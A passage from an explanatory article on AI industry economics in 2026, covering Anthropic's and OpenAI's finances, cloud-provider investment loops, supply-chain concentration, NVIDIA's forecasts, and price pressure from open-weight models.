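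Anthropic has been in the opposite position, with an operating loss in the first half of 2026 but about $3.45 billion of free cash flow, partly because pay in shares reduces profit without using cash. It spent only $482 million on equipment because it rented most of its computing capacity, and rent counts as a cost immediately. Tully reports that Anthropic now plans to buy some of the chips for data centres that other companies operate. Chips and other equipment make up about 80% of a data centre's cost. As Anthropic replaces rent with equipment, its reported profit will depend more on how long it expects that equipment to last.

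### Sellers that invest in their customers

Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. All three also sell computing capacity to AI developers, so the money they invest can return to them as revenue.

Suppose a cloud provider buys $10 billion of new shares in a developer, which spends the money on computing capacity from the provider. If the capacity costs $6 billion to supply, the provider reports $10 billion of revenue and $4 billion of profit. But the revenue is its own $10 billion coming back, so it has spent $6 billion overall and owns shares that may or may not be worth $10 billion. If the developer fails, the provider writes off the shares and is $6 billion worse off.

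Such sales are real in the sense that the developer uses the computing capacity. Whether they can continue depends on how much of the bill the developer's own customers can cover. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue covered less than half of its roughly $21 billion in costs, even without counting pay in shares. Investors' money or earlier savings had to cover the rest. Anthropic's operations generated $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of the year, so its customers were paying enough to cover its computing bills then.

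A seller's investments can also distort its profit. When a developer's shares or convertible notes rise in value, a seller that holds them may report a gain even though its sales haven't grown. Operating profit leaves out most such gains, so it is safer than net income for judging what a company earns from selling AI. At NVIDIA, for example, operating profit rose by 22% between the last two quarters, while net income rose by 9%.

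### What could preserve high returns

NVIDIA's margins depend on chips remaining scarce, and they might remain so partly because few companies can supply the parts and equipment. Akimitsu calculated the HHI for successive stages of AI production, and the last column gives the equivalent number of equal-sized firms.

| Stage | HHI | Equal-sized firms |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the most advanced models | 1,150 | 8.7 |
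| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Lithography machines for the most advanced chips | 10,000 | 1 |

The ranking fits the weak profits of model developers, which have many competitors. But concentration at the other end of the chain doesn't necessarily raise US profits, because the companies that dominate packaging and lithography are foreign. Akimitsu also argues that when a scarce input is a small part of a product's cost, a higher price for it hardly changes that cost, so the main danger is losing the supply altogether. But AI chips make up so much of a data centre's cost that their price matters to every company that rents computing capacity.

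Buyers clearly paid a lot for scarce capacity in 2026, as the price of Anthropic's short-term capacity shows. But NVIDIA's forecast does not suggest that its advantage is still growing. According to secwatch.observer, the company expects revenue of $130 billion next quarter and a gross margin of 71–72%, about three points lower than last quarter. Revenue would be 12% higher than last quarter, but next quarter has an extra week. Per week, revenue would grow by about 4% and operating profit would stay roughly flat. The forecast assumes no sales of data-centre computing products to China.

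NVIDIA has also promised to buy $390 billion of supplies, more than three years of its current production costs, up from $279 billion a quarter earlier. The commitments secure scarce parts that competitors might want, but they would become a burden if demand for AI chips fell.

The money needed to compete may keep out new model developers. Anthropic's commitments for the next two decades came to $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, including $121.3 billion to Google's cloud business. Paying for them would take 13 years of revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, concludes that its annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Few newcomers could raise this much money, but high fixed costs protect profits only if revenue eventually exceeds them. OpenAI, for example, is very hard to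 copy but still loses money.

Lock-in, which makes it hard for customers to change supplier, seems stronger for cloud providers than for developers. Tully describes seven computing contracts worth $630 billion. Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of that commitment, so it has to pay that share whether or not it needs the capacity. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900% from its own customers, which means that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. This doesn't show that they would find it hard to leave, because customers can increase their spending this quickly on a useful product even if they could easily switch to a competitor's model.

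Anthropic also depends on a few large customers. Its top five accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, which gives them power to negotiate discounts. Another 5–7% of its revenue this year came from customers it later found were breaking its usage policies, and it would lose that revenue if it closed their accounts.

### What could erode them

Developers are already cutting prices. According to Nolan, Anthropic estimated that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion because customers used its models more. OpenAI also grew by almost half in that quarter after what The Straits Times calls "aggressive price cuts".

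Revenue growth that comes from lower prices may add little profit. Suppose a developer sells 100 units at $1 each, and each unit needs 50 cents of computing. It has $50 left for other costs. If it cuts the price to 70 cents and sells 200 units, its revenue rises by 40%, but it has only $40 left. To gain from the price cut, it also has to reduce the computing needed for each unit.

Open-weight models put further pressure on prices. Their developers publish the trained model for anyone to download, so an application company can run one on rented computers without paying the developer for each use. In the law-firm example, the application company would pay the cloud provider $50 instead of paying the developer $60. The developer would lose its $10 of value added, and the application company could keep the saving or charge the law firm less. The chip maker would still receive $40, and its sales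 would rise if a lower price attracted more users.

Cheap open-weight models can therefore shift income from one AI seller to another without reducing the sellers' total. This would give NVIDIA a reason to encourage them, and in 2026 it agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing such models. The effect on developers depends on how many customers accept an open-weight model instead of the best proprietary one. Growing competition from open-weight models would first appear as lower prices and margins for developers, while chip sales held steady or grew.

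New companies are also entering the cloud business. NVIDIA's sales to smaller AI clouds, industrial companies and other enterprises almost tripled in a year, to $47.5 billion. Its sales to the largest data-centre companies grew by about 70%, so their share of its data-centre revenue fell from 69% to 56%. The faster-growing group includes companies that use the chips themselves, so these figures don't measure competition between clouds precisely. But the largest providers were not the only ones to get the newest chips. Specialised providers such as CoreWeave and Nebius received Vera Rubin systems alongside Google and Microsoft. Each additional provider makes it harder for the others to charge high prices for computing capacity.
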